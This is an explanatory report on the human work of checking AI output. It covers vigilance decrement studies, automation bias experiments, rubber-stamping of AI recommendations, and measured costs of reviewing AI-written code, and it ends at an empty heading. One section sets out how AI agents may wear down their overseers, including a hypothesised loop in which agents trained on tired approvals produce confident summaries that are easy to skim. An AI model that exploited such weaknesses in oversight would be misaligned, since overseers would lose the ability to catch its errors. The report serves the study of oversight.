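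People can reduce some of the work of checking by preparing in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. The preparation takes work, but each check afterwards takes almost none, so preparing is most worthwhile when a machine will produce many answers to the same kind of question. Better AI will not necessarily reduce the remaining work. Ma notes that people who profit from plausible but worthless papers can keep using cheap, unreliable systems, and that a better checker still has to work through every paper they submit.

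Whether anyone checks AI work depends on who bears the consequences of an error. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because courts have punished those who filed invented citations, which makes skipping the check more expensive than doing it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect work to go unchecked where the harm falls on others. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, while the need for human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The result is a growing "runaway risk zone" of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which companies can profit from deploying unchecked. They also warn against using AI to verify AI, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

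### Which tasks have a good check

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the available information settles the answer. For a formal proof or a fully specified program, the request contains all the information needed. For a diagnosis, some information is missing, but more tests could supply it. For creative writing, no amount of information would settle the answer. Even a settled answer can be hard to check. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, but Irving and colleagues observe that people cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, unless they play about as well as it does.

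The table therefore rates the check, not the work being checked. A check is complete if work that passes it has no error that matters, cheap if it takes much less effort than producing the work, and mechanical if a computer can run it without human judgement. The last column shows whether the check's result can arrive before the work takes effect.

| Task | Complete? | Cheap? | Mechanical? | Before the action? |
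|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku or factorising a number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a proof in a language that a computer can check | Yes, for the theorem as written | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic, checked by its last digit | No, it misses errors that are multiples of ten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing code that has a set of tests | No, it covers only the tested cases | Yes, once the tests exist | Yes | Usually |
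| Writing code without security holes | Rarely | No | Partly | Only if the release can wait |
| Placing a trade within milliseconds, checked against limits on size and price | No, a bad trade can be within the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a person's review comes too late |
| Writing a factual report | No, omissions are hard to see | Often not | Partly | Yes, if publication can wait |
| Diagnosing a patient | Rarely, though more tests help | It varies | Partly | It depends on the urgency |
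| Proposing a new diet | No | No, a trial takes years | No | Only if people wait for the trial |
| Choosing a product strategy | No | No | No | Rarely, because the results come later |
| Writing a short story | No, readers disagree about what is good | Yes, reading it is quick | No | Yes |

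## Laboratory studies of people watching for rare failures

When automated checks miss some important errors, a person has to find the rest, and these are rare if the machine works well. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators on British aircraft kept missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why in 1943.

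### The clock test

Mackworth made a laboratory version of the operators' job. For two hours, an observer watched a pointer like a clock hand move round a blank white face in small steps, one a second. The observer had to report each time the pointer took a double step. Each half-hour contained 12 double steps, at irregular intervals, among about 1,800 ordinary ones.

Observers detected about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second. Detection then fell only slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field, reports that later studies mostly found the same early drop and levelling off, though individuals often differ from the group pattern. Mackworth's observers missed about 15% of the signals even when fresh, and fatigue or boredom added another 10 points.

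According to the historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), he could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

People can detect fewer signals because they become worse at telling them from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. Suppose a watcher is looking for faulty items and forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Impressions of good items average 0 and impressions of faulty ones average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here. The response criterion is the level of suspicion above which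 the watcher reports a fault.

With the criterion at 1, the watcher reports 84% of the faulty items (hits) and 16% of the sound ones (false alarms). The table shows three ways the hit rate could then fall to about 50%.

| Change | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| The criterion rises to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 50% | 16% |
| The watcher's attention lapses 40% of the time, and they report nothing then | 50% | 10% |

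A manager who counts only hits cannot tell these cases apart, although they need different remedies. A watcher whose criterion has risen can still tell sound items from faulty ones, and may only need a reason to report doubtful ones. Lapses are harder to identify because the standard formula, applied to the last row, gives a sensitivity of 1.3 and a stricter criterion, even though the watcher judges as well as ever when paying attention.

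In 1979 Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls mainly when a task both loads memory and presents events rapidly. In one of his experiments, four groups listened for 45 minutes to sounds played at a rate of 15 or 30 a minute. Two groups had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. The other two had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with their memory of earlier tones. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the memory task at the faster rate, but the criterion became stricter in all four groups.

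In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell during the watch in the great majority of conditions. The average drop was 0.73 standard deviations and the median was 0.55. Parasuraman's combination of fast events and memory load still stood out when people judged physical features such as loudness or brightness. For those tasks, the predicted drop rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. But sensitivity also fell in fast tasks that used letters or digits and put no load on memory, where the drop reached about 0.5.

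Some of these losses may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek pointed out in 2016 that many watchers make almost no false alarms. If such a watcher becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall further, so calculated sensitivity drops. They tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. One group saw lures, which were words for other animals, as often as it saw targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted every word. When they compared targets only with lures, which people sometimes mistook for targets, the decline disappeared but the shift to a stricter criterion remained. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that such artefacts occur, but argues that they don't justify dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity.

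### Why detection falls

On one account, watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. This predicts that performance will decline more steeply on harder tasks, as several experiments have found. It also fits the finding that lack of sleep worsens the decline. But Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) object in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that depletion does not explain why performance drops so soon or why a brief break restores it so quickly.

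If boredom causes the decline, people should do worst on easy, monotonous tasks, because their attention drifts to their own thoughts. Some experiments support this too. People have done worse on an undemanding task alone than with a second task added, and better when the targets were more varied. They also report more unrelated thoughts as the watch goes on. But boredom poorly explains declines on complex, absorbing tasks. Both accounts could be partly right if watchers do best at moderate demand. One experiment found a decline at low and high demand and none in between, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the result does not always replicate.

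The opportunity-cost model treats the decline in performance as a choice, though usually an unconscious one. The mind keeps comparing the value of continuing with the value of whatever else it could be doing. In this model no resource has run out, so a large enough reward should restore performance for as long as it is offered. In practice, rewards have helped only briefly. This is hard to explain with the opportunity-cost model, and also with a simple depletion theory, in which a tired watcher should be unable to improve at all.

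A lapse is a moment when the watcher takes in nothing from the task. Depletion, boredom and a tempting alternative could each cause lapses, so the lapse account mainly describes how detection fails and need not compete with those explanations. Researchers can test it by varying signal strength. A watcher with reduced sensitivity misses weak signals but still catches strong ones, while a watcher whose attention lapses also misses some unmistakable ones. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Later studies with the same method found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses.

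### Judging numbers instead of dials

In most of this research, people had to notice a flicker, a tone or a jump. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to reading reports. They analysed the responses of 180 people who played cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, representing activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, each with a standard deviation of 20, and one set in five was malicious. A person who looked at only one number could reach a sensitivity of at most 1. Averaging all four would halve the random variation and raise the limit to 2.

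The researchers assumed that people either estimated the average and compared it with a criterion, or lapsed and guessed. The chance that someone reports an attack is then:

(1 − lapse rate) × chance that the estimate exceeds the criterion + lapse rate × chance of guessing "attack"

Between the first four minutes and the last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and people became less likely to guess during a lapse that there was an attack. But their estimates of the average became more accurate, perhaps through practice, and the criterion did not change. These changes were small and partly cancelled out, so the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

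This result is mildly encouraging for people who review text or figures, but 12 minutes is a short watch, and a failure rate of one in five is not rare. Earlier experiments with symbols also had conflicting results. In 1984 Joel Warm and colleagues found that detection fell over time when people applied a simple rule to pairs of digits, but rose when they applied a more complicated one. Other researchers could not reproduce the rise.

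### Supervising automated systems

People who supervise automation usually do more than watch a single dial. In one simulation, 131 students supervised four unmanned aircraft for two hours. In the harder of their two main tasks, the software marked the tanks it classified as hostile in a picture, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike. The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for half the students and 60% for the rest.

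With the less reliable software, accuracy on this task held steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The decline began later than in most laboratory watches. The students could see the aircraft nearing the end of their routes, so the recovery looks like renewed effort, which would be hard to explain if they were simply exhausted. With the more reliable software, the decline was smaller. The students also followed the software's advice on strikes less as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired people to rely on it more. Fatigue therefore does not always lead to automation bias, in which people follow a recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. But the software was wrong 13% or 40% of the time, so its users had frequent reminders to check it, and they were students rather than military operators.

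Partly automated cars fail much less often. They steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. On average, supervising the car took as much mental effort as driving it. Yet drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on (a medium-sized effect of 0.51). Vasta and Biondi suggest drivers do this to relieve boredom.

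The evidence that drivers also take up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall effect was 0.28, but three simulator samples accounted for most of it, and studies on real roads found no significant difference. These experiments measured glances and effort, but not whether drivers missed hazards. Looking away causes harm only if a hazard appears in the meantime, as in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down.

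### Rare faults and false alarms

People also miss more faults because faults are rare, even at the start of a watch, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each picture stayed in view until the person answered, so people had time to find the tools but stopped searching too soon.

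Signal detection theory shows why a reasonable person might behave like this. In the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 2, the criterion that produces the fewest errors in total is:

1 + ½ ln(share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items)

If half the items are faulty, the best criterion is 1, and the watcher catches 84% of the faults. If one in a hundred is faulty, the best criterion rises to 3.3, and the watcher catches only about 10%. When faults are this rare, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should call almost every item sound. That is a bad policy when a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm. If a missed fault does a hundred times as much harm, the best criterion returns to about 1. But reviewers may never see the harm from missed faults, while colleagues complain about every false alarm.

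Those complaints will be frequent. Suppose a reviewer, or a machine that screens work for reviewers, catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound items. One item in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 100,000 items:

- 100 are faulty, and 90 of them raise an alarm;
- 99,900 are sound, and 4,995 of them raise an alarm;
- so 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, which is 1.8%.

If checking each alarm takes 20 minutes, finding each real fault takes almost 19 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. The screening is still useful, because faults are about 18 times as common among the alarms as in the original work, and only about one in 9,500 of the items that raised no alarm is faulty. But real faults are still rare among the alarms, so the low-prevalence effect also applies to the person checking them.

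### From the laboratory to real jobs

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that researchers produce the decrement themselves by imposing dull, artificial tasks that nobody would choose to do. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that detection also declines in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. These studies show that something like the decrement exists outside the clock test, but not how large it is in a given job.

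Vigilance tasks differ a great deal. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) listed 18 features of classic vigilance research, such as an isolated watcher, rare and brief signals, and no feedback, and looked for them in 69 tasks from experiments on drivers' vigilance. Tasks that used ordinary driving had an average of 36% of the features, while tasks added to the driving, such as pressing a button at a tone, had 64%. Applying results from classic vigilance research directly to driving is therefore risky. However, the published descriptions of the ordinary driving tasks did not show whether another 46% of the features were present, so the real overlap could be much greater.

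Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, are more confident that the laboratory findings apply to real work. They cite a review of occupational research in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. They accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, but think AI will make the problem worse. A radiologist who used to search for tumours may now mostly watch for an algorithm's mistakes, and will be less prepared to notice one if they are rarer.

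Much review of AI output, however, has an advantage over radar work, because a mistake in a report stays on the page while a double step lasts only a moment. In 1971 the vigilance researcher Donald Broadbent concluded that people do not get worse over time at detecting signals that remain in view. Reviewers who set their own pace and can reread a passage should therefore suffer less from the decrement than someone watching an agent's actions scroll past, though they lose some of that advantage if a quota forces them to move on. The low-prevalence effect is probably the greater danger for them, because it appeared even when people could look for as long as they liked.

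### What helps

Short breaks are among the best-supported ways to help people stay watchful. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, people who worked without interruption detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as time went on. Giving another group a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced both problems and took up about a tenth of the working time.

Rotation should work for the same reason, and Mackworth's figures allow a rough estimate of its benefit. One observer working for two hours misses about 23% of the signals. If a fresh observer took over every half-hour, they would together miss about 15%, so rotation would prevent about a third of the misses, but not those that even a fresh observer makes. Sharpe and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed limit on how long anyone should monitor without a break. They also report that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil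 can substantially reduce the decrement but not remove it.

Feedback worked for Mackworth because he knew when each signal had occurred. In real work, nobody knows which faults the reviewer has missed. An organisation can plant known faults and tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught them, as airport security systems do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Planting faults also makes them less rare. If 10 items in 1,000 are faulty, adding 100 faulty items raises the share from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe's experiment, misses fell from 30% to 16% with the same change in prevalence, so the organisation might nearly halve its miss rate by reviewing 10% more items.

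That estimate assumes that planted faults resemble real ones. If planted faults are easier to spot, or all of one kind, reviewers may learn to find only those. Planting faults also increases false alarms. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose with it. This suggests that planted faults mostly make people more willing to report something, rather than better at telling good work from bad.

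Giving the watcher something to do can help more than any of these. In a simulation by Parsons and colleagues, people watched for threats to an unmanned aircraft and could destroy each one they detected, and the usual decline in performance over time disappeared. Letting people control the pace of a task has also improved their performance. But activity alone is not enough. The students who supervised four aircraft had several tasks to switch between, and their accuracy still fell after 45 minutes. People reviewing AI-written work would benefit from an activity that requires a fresh judgement on each item, such as working out the expected answer before looking at the machine's. This takes longer than reading and approving, so each person can review fewer items.

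## Experiments on people approving machine recommendations

A reviewer who must approve or reject every item can approve one just because the machine recommended it, although they cannot overlook it the way a radar operator can. In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure how often this happens, using flight simulations. Researchers now run similar experiments with language models.

### The flight simulation experiments

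Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In the first, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions. They had to notice and correct any malfunction the system missed. For some participants the system handled a constant 9 or 14 of every 16 malfunctions, and for others it switched between these rates every ten minutes. People noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. In the second experiment the engine was their only task, and they noticed nearly all the failures in both conditions. Apparently they were able to see the failures, but watched a system with constant reliability less closely when they had other work.

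In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested bad advice as well as missed alarms. Eighty students flew a similar simulation, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. During six events the aid gave no alert, and students who had it responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. Failing to act because the machine raised no alarm is called an error of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time, which is called an error of commission. They could have checked the recommendation with a glance at the gauges, so making a check easy does not guarantee that people will do it.

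*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, distinguished the two underlying problems. Automation complacency is a failure of attention in which people check too little, usually because other tasks compete for their time. Automation bias is a failure of decision-making in which people give the machine's advice too much weight, sometimes after looking at the evidence against it. The two overlap, and both affect experts as well as novices. A lighter workload may help reviewers who check too little, but it won't help those who read the contrary evidence and discount it.

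### Telling justified reliance from rubber-stamping

When a machine is nearly always right, approving its recommendations is usually correct, so a high approval rate alone proves nothing. Suppose four reviewers go through 1,000 machine recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong items caught | Sound items rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
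| Rejects 20 items at random | 98% | 0.4 of 20, on average | 19.6, on average | 96.1% |
| Examines the items well | 98% | 16 of 20 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Distrusts the machine | 90% | 16 of 20 | 84 | 91.2% |

The random and careful reviewers have the same approval rate but different catch rates. The catch rate doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the distrustful one, who rejects 84 sound items. An organisation therefore needs to know both how many wrong items its reviewers catch and how many sound ones they reject.

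Planting known errors can show what share of them a reviewer catches, but a precise estimate requires many errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, also warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Researchers can instead run an experiment in which they vary the machine's recommendation at random and see whether the reviewer's decision follows it.

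Another test compares reviewers' results with what blind approval would have achieved. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who received a recommended treatment chose the best option 56% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have led them to the best option only about 32% of the time, so they were not approving it automatically.

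Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described staying active in a conversation with an AI without really thinking about its content, so visible activity can be an unreliable sign of diligence. Some had also deliberately checked less because little was at stake or they had good reason to trust the system.

Overriding the machine can be a mistake too. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. When the researchers made them more concerned about how others saw them, participants followed the AI less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. When they overrode the AI, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

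### Whether people improve on the machine

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, perhaps because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases where the AI is better are probably more common now. However, average accuracy doesn't show whether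 reviewers prevented the few most harmful errors, and preventing those may be why an organisation employs them.

A better AI can also make its reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. He gave some recruiters AI recommendations and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged the candidates less accurately than those with the worse one.

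### Written rationales

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers spot more errors when they can read the machine's reasons. The study had 228 evaluators at MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises: 72 staff, judges or affiliates of MIT Solve, and 156 students or recent graduates. They screened 48 entries to a health competition, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Every evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The table shows how often their decisions matched the AI's. Evaluators in the first column could not see its recommendation, so their agreement is a baseline.

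| Entries | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| AI recommended rejecting on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation alone. The rationale made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. The rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

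In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that rationales led to no better choices than bare recommendations. The versions differ on whether evaluators with rationales did better than those without any AI. The latest one, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, finds that they did not, and that they rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The AI was strict by design. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, so the researchers set a confidence threshold that let only 42% pass, while evaluators without AI passed 68%. The experiment therefore shows how hurried people respond to a strict AI, and a more lenient one might have led them to accept too many entries.

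Explanations work better when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Ruth Cohen and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and answered correctly on 27.5% of the questions the AI got wrong. With the AI's explanations, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%.

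On visual puzzles the pattern reversed. People caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right, though the differences between the conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern probably reversed because readers can check a logical argument against the question line by line, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers first titled the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" but dropped that phrase in revision.

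Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task, or when people have more to gain from being right. Their participants were finding their way through mazes, where a simple explanation can save a lot of work.

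An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping people catch the machine's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one reason. When an explanation was available, people looked more at it and less at the shift plan they had to judge. Their acceptance rate did not change significantly.

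### Less time for each decision

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates beside them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test.

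In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, but the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. Across all the images, experts also moved closer to the AI's figure when they had less time. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

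The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it corrected only 29 judgements about the 25% limit, while 38 went from right to wrong. An aid can therefore improve estimates overall and still do harm near the limit that decides a patient's treatment. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 may have been ordinary inconsistency.

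Experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania show a similar dependence on advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the first, in which 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who could consult one were about 25 points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In a later experiment with a time limit, good advice partly made up for the lost time, but bad advice still reduced accuracy.

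Researchers have varied the time limit more often than the number of items each person reviews. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Everyone had the same heavy load, so the workshops cannot show how many errors a lighter one would have prevented.

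Records from doctors' computers suggest that overloaded people sometimes dismiss recommendations instead of approving them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a clinical reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Overload probably pushes people towards whichever response takes least effort, which is dismissing the reminder for a busy doctor and clicking "approve" for a busy reviewer. An organisation could therefore make "hold for later" the default for risky items.

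### Judging first, waiting and accountability

Reviewers are more independent if they form a view before seeing the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before the AI's recommendation appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation from the start. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

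Making a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation protects people from a bad recommendation, but it can also make them stick to a bad first answer, especially when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, reviews earlier experiments on time pressure. In one, people who had already made a decision were less willing to change it in response to the AI when they had less time. In another, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, if they saw the recommendation first.

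An organisation need not require reviewers to judge every item before seeing the machine's recommendation. If they do this for a random sample, comparing their first and final answers with the correct answers shows how often the machine corrects them and how often it misleads them. A forced delay is simpler, but it only gives people time to think, and some will use that time for something else.

The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. In a follow-up to the flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect. A manager who praises reviewers for clearing the queue therefore holds them accountable for the wrong thing. Rewards for good outcomes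 can also discourage people from looking closely. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal bias against women or non-White borrowers.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

These remedies assume that reviewers could do the job well if they tried. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents gradually erodes this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about plant operators' fading skills to people who use agents, and add that answering repeated requests for permission is tiring.

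Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers train later agents on these approvals as signs of success, those agents will produce more such summaries, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaking the loop by having reviewers regularly do the task without AI and by not letting anyone who benefits from approval act as a reviewer. Organisations could also track whether reviewers take longer over more complicated work, and could plant errors, treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on these measures without reviewing any better.

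Much of their evidence on today's agents comes from users' own accounts, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Some of the best evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

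People may also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that explanations can do much for a reviewer too tired to read them.

A stronger reply is that in some jobs human judgement is not worth preserving as a check. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He thinks decision-makers who recognise this should commit in advance to following the AI. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her colleagues gives this some support, because adding people tended to reduce accuracy where the AI alone did better than people alone.

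Himmelreich's case is strongest for repeated decisions with measurable outcomes, such as reading a standard type of scan. It is much weaker for an agent that may delete files or move money in untested situations, where no record shows that it makes better decisions than people do. Even for routine decisions, somebody has to notice if the machine gets worse, and in many fields that takes people who can still do the work themselves.

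## Measured costs of checking AI-produced work

Few organisations record how long they spend checking what AI produces, but researchers have measured the time or money needed to check some code, news articles and mathematical proofs, and the amounts vary widely. Checking a short article can cost more than a hundred times as much as generating it. A computer can take minutes to check a proof that one person would need decades to read.

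### Programmers working with AI

The best-known trial is already dated because it tested the tools of early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on mature projects that they had known for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

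Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means about 11 of the 119 minutes with AI. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers.

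Other programmers did better, even with older tools. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers completed a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though the estimate was imprecise. The trial timed only the engineers, so it would not have captured any extra time their colleagues later spent reviewing the code.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 but concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Philipp Dubach, a blogger, reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of developers admitted withholding tasks that they did not want to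 do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimates its benefit. In a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Timing each task also makes less sense than it did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. The research organisation Epoch AI instead studied the code that contributors added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates.

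That measures output, not how carefully anyone read it. If reviewing a change takes a fifth of the time needed to write it by hand, code that would take 24 hours to write by hand takes nearly five hours to review. A colleague would spend most of the working day checking one person's work.

### What a fact-check costs

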